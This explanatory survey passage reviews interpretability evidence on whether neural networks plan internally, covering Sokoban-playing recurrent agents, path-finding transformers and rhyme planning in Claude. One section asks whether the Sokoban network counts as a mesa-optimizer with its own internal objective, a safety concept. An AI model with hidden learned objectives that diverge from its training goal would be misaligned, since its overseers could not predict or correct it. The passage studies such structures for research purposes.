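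The critic suggested testing this with helpmates, chess problems in which both sides cooperate to get one of the kings checkmated. The board and the legal moves stay the same but the goal changes, so most of what Leela has learned about good moves no longer applies. If Leela has a general way of looking ahead, a little extra training should be enough for it to solve helpmates, while a network that relies on patterns would have to learn new ones. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so even a positive result would be hard to interpret.

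## Does a Sokoban-playing network plan internally?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there, and the level is lost. A less obvious mistake is to push the nearest box onto the nearest target when that blocks the only passage to another target. Like chess, Sokoban rewards thinking ahead, but a much smaller network can learn to play it well, and researchers have traced a good part of one such network's computation to its weights.

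The network's design comes from Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards without being given a model that predicts what each move will do, or a search procedure to run on such a model. In the version that later studies examined, the agent gains 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step.

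The design, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 grids, called channels, with one number per square in each grid. A layer updates each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC(3,3), the version that most studies use, has three layers and runs them three times for every move. Each run is called a "tick", and the three ticks give nine layers of computation per move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation with the same weights, which a transformer can't do within a forward pass.

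After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, each with four boxes. With seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, saying that a planner should handle new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. The network did all three, but a network might do so without planning.

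### Time to think

The use of extra time is the most suggestive of the three. Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though nothing on the board had changed while it waited.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an open copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters, and found that waiting six steps gave a net gain of 4.7 per cent in levels solved. The agent newly solved 6.9 per cent of levels but failed 2.2 per cent that it had solved without waiting. In the levels where waiting helped, the agent without extra time had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

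The agent also often walks in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points per step. Most of this pacing seems to give the network more time to compute. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also trained new copies that could stay still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these copies replaced many of their circles with waiting.

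This still doesn't show what the network computes. It might use the time to extract more complicated features of the current board, as a deeper network could, without representing any future move.

### Reading the plan off the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained. To count as planning, they required the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

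For the first condition, the researchers looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". A linear probe with 160 parameters, reading the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, could predict both. Probes that received the raw board did far worse, so the probes weren't working out the answers by themselves.

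The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. The network gradually builds several routes at once, extending some forward from a box and others backward from a target. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that explores from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker, because it is mostly selected examples. In one, the arrows trace a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replace it with a longer one. In another, the network reassigns a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps in 1,000 levels, and the decoded plan matched its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of improvement when the agent paced in circles. The decoded plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step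 during pacing, compared with 1.4 at similar moments without it.

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares on the short route, and also added the probe's direction for a move onto the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

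| What the researchers redirected | Vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's walk | From random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | From random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked, though their success varied a lot between vectors, so disturbing the short route in almost any way sometimes works. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

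These were simple, hand-made levels. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on standard hard levels, trying to redirect a box. An attempt at a given direction worked 49.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5 per cent of the time. The agent tended to resist directions that would have jammed the box against a wall. That could be a sign of evaluation, but the researchers had changed only one square of the stored plan, and the rest still contradicted the change.

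Showing that a network represents its future moves is easier than finding the procedure that produces them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but withheld their paper and blocked web access. The teams recovered 75.8 per cent of the original findings on average. They did best on the probing results but missed how the network forms its plans, which grow from both ends.

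### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to the weights that construct it. They inspected all 96 channels of the open DRC(3,3) network and found that they could read the plan without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 20 describe how boxes move, 10 describe how the agent moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

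Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 steps, and others are long-term, covering steps about 10 to 50 ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, a long-term channel holds the value for the second push until the first has happened. That value then moves into a short-term channel.

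A route begins with weights that respond to the contents of the board. They switch on a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments. For a "box right" channel along a single row, leaving out the network's gates and the other channels, the update is roughly

$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = a\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) + e(x),$$

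where $R(x)$ is the channel's value at square $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The first term extends the plan forward. If the agent is going to push a box right from square 4, the box will arrive at square 5, and the agent may push it right again from there. The second term extends the plan backward. If the plan needs a box to leave square 5, a push from square 4 is one way of getting it there. The last term, $e(x)$, comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls.

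The weights $a$ and $b$ encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Training has therefore produced part of a model of the game, although nobody supplied one. Similar but weaker kernels pass values between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. Because these kernels are weaker, routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. When a route runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along the route and cancels its squares one after another. In one 20×20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value spread back to the junction and weakened the choice to go straight until a turn replaced it, and the new route met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values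 at the second wall positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, at moments when a planned square had just lost more than half its value next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The lower figure makes sense because negative values in short-term channels also help the network choose between directions.

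### Two equal routes

Suppose a box has to move down and to the right to reach its target, and the space between them is open. The agent can push it down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded what the network does with such a level. Parts of both routes are visible within the first step. At the box's square, "down" and "right" have similar values. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels fill in both routes from both ends. Meanwhile, each short-term channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions at the same square. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

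A simplified version with made-up weights shows how it breaks a tie. Let $d$ and $r$ be the values of "down" and "right" at the box's square, and let each update be

$$d_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ 1.5d - 0.7r), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ 1.4r - 0.7d).$$

If both start at 0.50, they go to 0.40 and 0.35, then 0.36 and 0.21, then 0.39 and 0.05, and then 0.55 and 0. "Down" wins only because it strengthens itself slightly more. The real network has the same bias towards "down", and it settles the choice by the end of the second step. The extension kernels then spread the result along the routes, so the winning route stabilizes and the other fades. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

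The network represents two candidate futures at once, and the researchers can identify the weights that make them compete. The chess studies mostly lacked this kind of evidence.

### How much does the mechanism explain?

Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values that the path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. There are 59 path channels, so erasing them all removes more information, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent. The agent clearly depends heavily on the stored plan, though the other channels also contribute.

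In a second test, the researchers used the explanation to repair a failure. The network trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by a constant, so that values would last over longer distances. They also had to replace the output stage, which accepts only one board size. Without further training, the agent then solved a 40×40 level that it had failed before. The constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text, but in an appendix the agent succeeds with 1.2, and in a run at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop. A network that had memorised patterns from small boards would be unlikely to improve so much from rescaling these weights.

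Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, all developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The solution therefore seems typical of this network design on Sokoban. For these four networks, however, the researchers relied on automatic labels and averaged weights, and didn't repeat all the interventions.

The explanation doesn't cover how the network decides when to leave one box and start on another. The researchers also couldn't find out why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses.

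### Has anyone found a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they likewise call the network a concrete example of one. Yet in the 2024 study of the same network, a largely overlapping team had concluded with low confidence that it does not search. They had looked for a separate value attached to each plan and hadn't found one. They also found little relation between the number of waiting steps a level required and the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine to solve it.

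A mesa-optimizer needs both search and an internal objective, and the later work makes a good case for the search. Besides the experiment with two equal routes, it includes one in which a box could reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. The researchers wrote most of both routes into the network's memory, stopping each one two squares from the target. The network chose the longer route. When they increased the gap in the longer route to three squares and kept the other at two, the network chose the shorter route. That change alone reversed the choice, so the network was comparing the two routes.

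The objective is harder to establish. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the path channels resemble a Q function from reinforcement learning, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as usual. Positive values spread back from targets along the routes that lead to them, negative values spread from walls, and the network selects the direction with the highest value at each square. The wording in the slides, "sort of a value function", is more cautious.

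The network's criterion for choosing routes differs from the reward in ways the researchers describe as benign. Each step costs 0.1 points, so a route that needs six more pushes is worth at least 0.6 points less, but the path channels don't record this cost. In ordinary play the network still prefers short routes, because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one usually connects first. When the experiment with the 13-square route removed that advantage, the preference disappeared. Straight routes also gain strength over winding ones, and some directions have a built-in advantage.

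The network has an output that estimates future reward, which its training algorithm uses. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected in 2024 that this output works by counting the squares the agent will cross. If so, the network computes something close to the length of its plan, but the mechanism that selects routes doesn't seem to use that length.

Whether a race between routes counts as following an objective depends on how we define an objective. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, explores outward from the start one step at a time and stops when it reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, and computer scientists readily call it search, though its only objective is a test for whether it has arrived. If such a test is enough, the Sokoban network qualifies, because the positive values at the targets serve the same function. The case is much weaker if a mesa-optimizer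 needs a measure that ranks finished plans, because the network's ranking results from speed, straightness and fixed biases.

The looser reading seems reasonable, but it makes the term "mesa-optimizer" less alarming than it may sound. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier project by one of the Sokoban researchers, describes a network that marks dead ends in a maze and spreads the marks until only the route to the goal is left. The post calls this network technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban network also falls well short of general search. It can plan for new arrangements of boxes and targets, but the weights that start its routes respond specifically to targets, so planning for a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets, would probably require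 different weights.

The network also doesn't seem to evaluate its plans for all four boxes together. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched it put a box on a target, remove it, put another box on the same target, and repeat this indefinitely. Each route makes sense for its own box, but together they never solve the level. Such failures are rare, and the network usually identifies which box has to go first.

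### Local rules that add up to planning

Each extension kernel is a heuristic, such as "if a box is going to arrive here from the left, it will probably continue to the right". A researcher who found only that rule might reasonably group it with the rules in Othello-GPT. But a network made of such rules can still compare plans, as this one does, so relying on heuristics doesn't show that a network lacks internal search.

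The important difference is how the rules combine. In the arithmetic studies, late-layer neurons mostly add to the scores of possible answers. In the Sokoban network, the rules repeatedly act on each other's results, so a wall at the far end of a route can change the first push.

A critic could reply that the design makes this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. The network's memory is a map of the board, and the network repeatedly applies the same weights, which connect neighbouring squares. A push also moves a box to a neighbouring square. Nobody programmed the network to plan, but its architecture already does something close to spreading a route across a grid. When Guez and colleagues replaced the board-shaped memory with a flat list of numbers, the network solved only 74 per cent of the ordinary levels, and a flat network of this type gained nothing from extra time.

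Repetition seems less important than the board-shaped layout. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network that processes each board from scratch in a fixed stack of layers. It solved 97.9 per cent of the ordinary test levels, and a probe could read future box movements from it about as well as from DRC(3,3). Its plan formed across the early and middle layers instead of over time. The ResNet also keeps the layout of the board. These results show that its plan can be decoded, but not that it selects the plan in the same way as DRC(3,3).

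Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents closer to that case. They have a flat memory of 512 numbers and see only a 9×11 window of a 96×96 world, where they must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. A successful agent first explores in widening loops and later returns directly to food patches it has visited. Its choice of patch depends partly on how often it has eaten there before.

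The researchers also trained decoders to read the agent's past and future positions from its memory. In some experiments, they had trained the agent to report its own position, which encourages the memory to store this information. Agents without that extra training did worse in large worlds. The researchers describe the behaviour as "planning-like", which seems right. A decodable future position may only reflect the direction in which the agent is already heading, and the study's planning tests don't alter the network's representation of that position to see whether the agent changes course. Going straight back to a known food patch requires remembering where it is, but doesn't require comparing alternative routes.

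## Do small transformers learn to search when the task requires it?

The Sokoban network has two advantages over a standard transformer, because its memory is laid out like the board and it runs the same layers repeatedly. Since the argument from heuristics is mostly about transformers, a better test would be to train a transformer on a task that it can't do well without looking ahead. Researchers often use path-finding for this. The network receives a start, a goal and a list of connections between labelled points, and has to output the next point on a route to the goal. Several correct algorithms for the task are well known, so experimenters can check whether a network has learned one of them.

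### Climbing a tree backward

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on trees with 16 nodes. Each node leads to at most two others, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The network reads the connections, then the goal and the root, and writes the path from root to goal one node at a time. On new trees, it got 99.7 per cent of paths right. It couldn't have done this by memorising trees, because training used 150,000 of roughly $2 \times 10^{20}$ possible ones.

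Suppose the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, C leads to F, and E leads to the goal G. At A, the network has to choose between B and C, and nothing nearby shows which of them leads to G. Working backward from G requires no choices, because only E leads to G, only B leads to E, and only A leads to B.

The network works backward from the goal. In layer 1, the attention head copies the parent in each connection to the position of the child, so the position for G now also stores E. It also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the prompt, where the answer will appear. The head in layer 2 finds the connection that ends in G and copies E to the last position. Layer 3 does the same for E and copies B there. Layer 4 reaches A, the current node, so B is the right next step. The network outputs B and runs again to choose between D and E.

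To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the two outputs should match if the account is right. For example, the head in layer 3 should write the node two steps above the goal, so its output on any other tree with the same node in that position should work as a substitute. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance. This is strong evidence for claim 2, because the network chooses its next step using nodes further along the path. It isn't evidence of search in the narrow sense, because a tree has only one route back from the goal and so the network doesn't compare routes.

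Six layers allow at most five backward steps, because the first layer only prepares the connections. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. On a path from P0 to P7, for example, the last position has climbed from P7 to P4 by layer 4. If a spare position started at P4, it has reached P1 by then, and the last two layers can join the two pieces and output P1. But a useful piece isn't always available, because the network starts these extra climbs before it reads the goal, and a given spare position usually starts from the same node label in every tree. When the researchers replaced the contents of the spare positions with those from another tree, the network's preference for the right node barely changed on paths of up to five steps but fell markedly on longer ones.

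The network also has a fallback heuristic, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. At B, this rule picks E over D without tracing back from G, because D is a dead end. It works fairly well on long paths because they tend to have fewer branches. This small network therefore contains both an exact algorithm and a heuristic, and the length of the path determines how much each contributes.

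Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled lists but analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to involve similar mechanisms with minor variations.

### What the training target rewards

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that transformers failed completely on a task that looks easier. In a star graph, several arms of equal length lead from a central start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. If one arm runs S, A, B, C and another runs S, D, E, G, with G as the goal, the correct output is S, D, E, G.

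Language models are usually trained to predict the next token from the correct text so far. After S and D, the network can find the next node, E, by looking up the only connection that leads out of D, without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every node except D, the first step along the arm.

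The networks learned the cheat and guessed the first step, so with $d$ arms they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, even on test graphs with the same shape as the training graphs. When the experimenters supplied a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

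Bachmann and Nagarajan also explain why the first step is so hard to learn once the network uses the cheat for the rest. The network has to chain several operations, and the answer is right only if all of them are right. If the chain had 5 operations with 10 candidates for each, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and getting four operations right would earn no more reward than getting none right.

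Changing the training target solves much of the problem. When the networks had to write the path from the goal back to the start, even those trained from scratch learned the task. Another version kept the normal order but hid the correct nodes during training, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, and the network learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

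A smaller change can also be enough. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several future tokens at once but tested them writing one token at a time. On star graphs with two arms, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. In a simplified two-layer network, they found that the first layer attends to the goal and the second follows the connection that leads to it. The same network trained only on the next token lacked this structure.

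The benefit depends on the task and on exactly what the network is trained to predict. When Huang and colleagues trained networks to find values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent. On Countdown, where the network must combine given numbers to reach a target number, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 per cent. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted four tokens at once still failed on a star graph with five arms, while a network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) got close to 100 per cent accuracy on every star graph they tried by training the network to predict its own next internal state.

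Brinkmann's network learned to look ahead with ordinary next-token training, while the star-graph networks did not. The difference is probably that a tree can branch at every step, so the cheat fails for many of the nodes on the path. The choices nearest the goal need only a step or two of backward chaining, so the network can learn those first. Huang and colleagues found something similar on trees that branch at every node. Next-token training began to work as they added data or parameters, though predicting several tokens usually worked better.

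### Why one difficulty at a time is hard to learn

Removing the cheat doesn't by itself make the first step learnable. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to output only the first node on the correct arm, which removed the later nodes where the cheat works. Each network was trained on arms of a single length. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task with arms of three nodes, at least when there weren't too many arms, but failed with arms of four. Adding layers or attention heads didn't help. Fine-tuned large language models could only handle arms one or two nodes longer.

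The failed networks first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which gives the same accuracy as random guessing, and then memorised their training graphs. In most of the successful networks, attention concentrated on the connections along the path back from the goal, much as it did in Brinkmann's network.

The small network seems to be limited by the difficulty of discovering the method, since it could carry out more steps than it could find by itself. Xu and colleagues also trained it to write out the backward path, then gradually removed the written steps. It could then solve problems with two arms of six nodes each in a single forward pass. They suggest that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems has a similar effect, because a network that has learned to take two backward steps can take a third by repeating the same operation.

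### Search on graphs that branch in both directions

Trees and star graphs have a single route back from the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder task, based on directed graphs without cycles in which a node can have several parents as well as several children. The network has to name the next node on any path from the start to the goal. Working backward from the goal still involves choices, because some of the goal's ancestors may not be reachable from the start.

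The difficulty of each problem depends on its look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In randomly generated graphs, the look-ahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a "balanced" training set in which every look-ahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes.

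The network trained on random graphs did badly on problems that needed more steps, including some with look-aheads that had occurred in its training data. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on every test set. When the experimenters capped the training look-ahead at 12, the network still solved problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond 14.

To find out how the successful networks worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights and parts of the input, and traced which changes affected the answer. They concluded that the position for each node stores a set of nodes that it can reach or that can reach it, and that each layer merges these sets. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, node 1's set at first contains only node 2. Merging with node 2's set extends it to node 3. Node 3's set has meanwhile grown to reach node 5, so the next merge extends node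 1's set to node 5, and the one after that extends it to node 9. Three merges therefore cover eight steps, while Brinkmann's method covers one step per layer. The trained networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, which may explain why they didn't generalize further.

This algorithm explained the network's answers on almost all of the problems examined, and the researchers didn't find it when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network. It is closer to search than backward chaining is. If the network computes these sets for every node at once, as the researchers think, it explores wrong branches as well as the right one and picks a branch whose set contains the goal. But their test checked only for an unbroken series of merges along the correct path. Establishing Claim 3 would also require changing the sets on a rejected branch, for example by inserting the goal,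 to see whether the network switches to that branch.

Such an intervention seems feasible. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes transformers with internal features for the connections in a maze. Switching on extra connection features made the networks behave as if the maze had those connections, even when the total was more than some of the networks could handle as ordinary input. The networks therefore use an internal map of the maze, but the result doesn't show how they choose a route.

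Saparov's networks also provide only limited evidence of an objective. They can find a route to any node given as the goal, so they are retargetable within this one task. But when a graph had several paths to the goal, one was chosen at random as the correct answer, so training did not favor shorter routes. As with breadth-first search, the only internal standard the networks need is a test for whether a branch reaches the goal.

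For transformers with eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 nodes, bigger networks didn't consistently need less training to find the solution. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training won't give future transformers a robust ability to search, but they allowed that much larger models or other training methods might change this. The later results on training targets make the second possibility look realistic.

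### Training graphs that are too hard

A network deep enough to run the right algorithm may still learn a heuristic because of its training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed this on a related task, determining which pairs of nodes are connected by a path.

Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs, but nearly always failed on a graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. In random graphs, two nodes with many neighbours are usually connected by a path, so counting neighbours is a good heuristic. It fails badly when a graph consists of two separate groups and every node is linked to all the others in its own group, because all the nodes have many neighbours but no path joins the groups.

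Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve the task exactly if no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ steps apart, because each layer can triple the distance covered. Two layers can cover nine steps, the longest distance in a chain of ten nodes, so the network was deep enough for the chains but had learned the wrong method.

Ye and colleagues trace this to training graphs with connected nodes more than nine steps apart. The exact algorithm can't detect those connections in two layers, but counting neighbours often gives the right answer, so training strengthens that heuristic. When they removed these graphs from the training set, standard transformers learned a method that also worked on the chains. Including a small proportion of these graphs did no harm. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network can cover three steps, but it didn't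 generalize to three when its training graphs never required more than two.

This is a direct counterexample to treating a heuristic found in a trained transformer as a sign of what transformers generally learn. With the same architecture and task, the choice of training graphs determined whether the network learned the heuristic or the algorithm. The result is an example of an exact algorithm more than of internal search, because the network doesn't select a route. It also depends on researchers knowing the right algorithm and designing the data accordingly. If ordinary training data contain many problems that a network can't solve exactly but can often guess correctly, a similar pressure would favour heuristics.

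### Running the same layers again

Brinkmann's network had to learn "find the parent of this node" separately in five layers. A looped transformer avoids this by running one block of layers several times with the same weights, as the Sokoban network does. On harder problems, it can in principle run the block more times than it did in training.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a looped transformer on the connectivity task with three loops, on graphs made of separate four-node paths. With six loops and no further training, it correctly labelled every pair of nodes in a graph made of two separate 16-node paths. It missed real connections when run with fewer than six loops and reported false ones when run with more.

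The network is simple enough to show why. After $t$ loops, it computes

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that passes information from each node to its neighbours, so $P^{3^t}$ passes it along up to $3^t$ steps. All entries of $E$ are equal, so it connects every pair of nodes equally. Training usually sets $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If it were 0.999, the factor in front of the bracket would be 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. By then, little of the information that separates the two paths would remain. Yang and colleagues proved that training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1, which widens the range of loop counts that work. Their network omits several parts of a standard transformer, including the MLPs.

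*Inside the Loop* (2026) compares looped and ordinary transformers on a task where every node leads to exactly one other and the network must follow the links for a given number of steps. Probes detected the intermediate nodes one after another during the computation. In most training runs, the looped networks took about one step per loop when they had enough loops, and several when they didn't. The ordinary networks learned the task only with a lower learning rate or extra supervision. Sharing weights across loops therefore seems to make a repeated procedure easier to learn, but this task involves no search because it has no branches.

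A transformer can also repeat a computation by writing out the steps. In depth-first search, it follows one branch, records the nodes it visits, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. Saparov and colleagues found that three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tested, though larger graphs still took much more training. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough to carry out the procedure, and that training can find this solution if the examples are suitably balanced. It also proves that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before each written move, which gives nine steps for six layers and 33 for eight. Such a network could combine both kinds of search, writing out the branches it explores while looking ahead within its activations.

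## Do language models plan ahead without writing the plan down?

The path-finding transformers were trained on tasks they couldn't do well without looking ahead. A language model is trained mostly on ordinary text, where the preceding words are often enough to predict the next one fairly well. Rhyming couplets are harder, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first line, and the words before it have to lead up to it sensibly.

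A model writing a rhyming line could choose each word as it goes and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Before they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity, researchers at Anthropic guessed that it wrote without much planning.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it, using the same method that had revealed parallel pathways for addition in that model. Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings,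 "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, because "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". Consistent with this, tracing the word "like" in the original line showed that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like".

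The researchers also took a random sample of 25 poems and injected features for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. But the researchers tested its position in only that poem, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't measure how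 often the model does so.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later repeated the experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that position. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The descriptions can also contain false details, so the changed endings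 are better evidence than the descriptions.

### Why next-token training might reward preparation

Next-token training can reward a model for storing information before it needs it, because later positions can read earlier activations through attention. If information at the line break helps the model predict the rhyme several words later, training can strengthen the weights that store it there.

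*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. In the alternative, which it calls breadcrumbs, the information a model needs for the next token happens to be useful later too. For example, a model might represent the idea of a hungry animal because it helps predict the next word, and this would also make "rabbit" easier to predict later.

To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, whose computations at earlier positions are not adjusted to reduce errors on later tokens. They first used an artificial task that a two-layer network could do well only by preparing values in advance. Ordinary training nearly eliminated the error, while the myopic network did little better than one that always answered zero.

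On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of

$$e^{-3.28} \approx 3.8\% \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-3.40} \approx 3.3\%.$$

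A version that couldn't read earlier tokens reached only about 0.5 per cent. GPT-2 therefore got most of the benefit of earlier text from breadcrumbs. In the Pythia models, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

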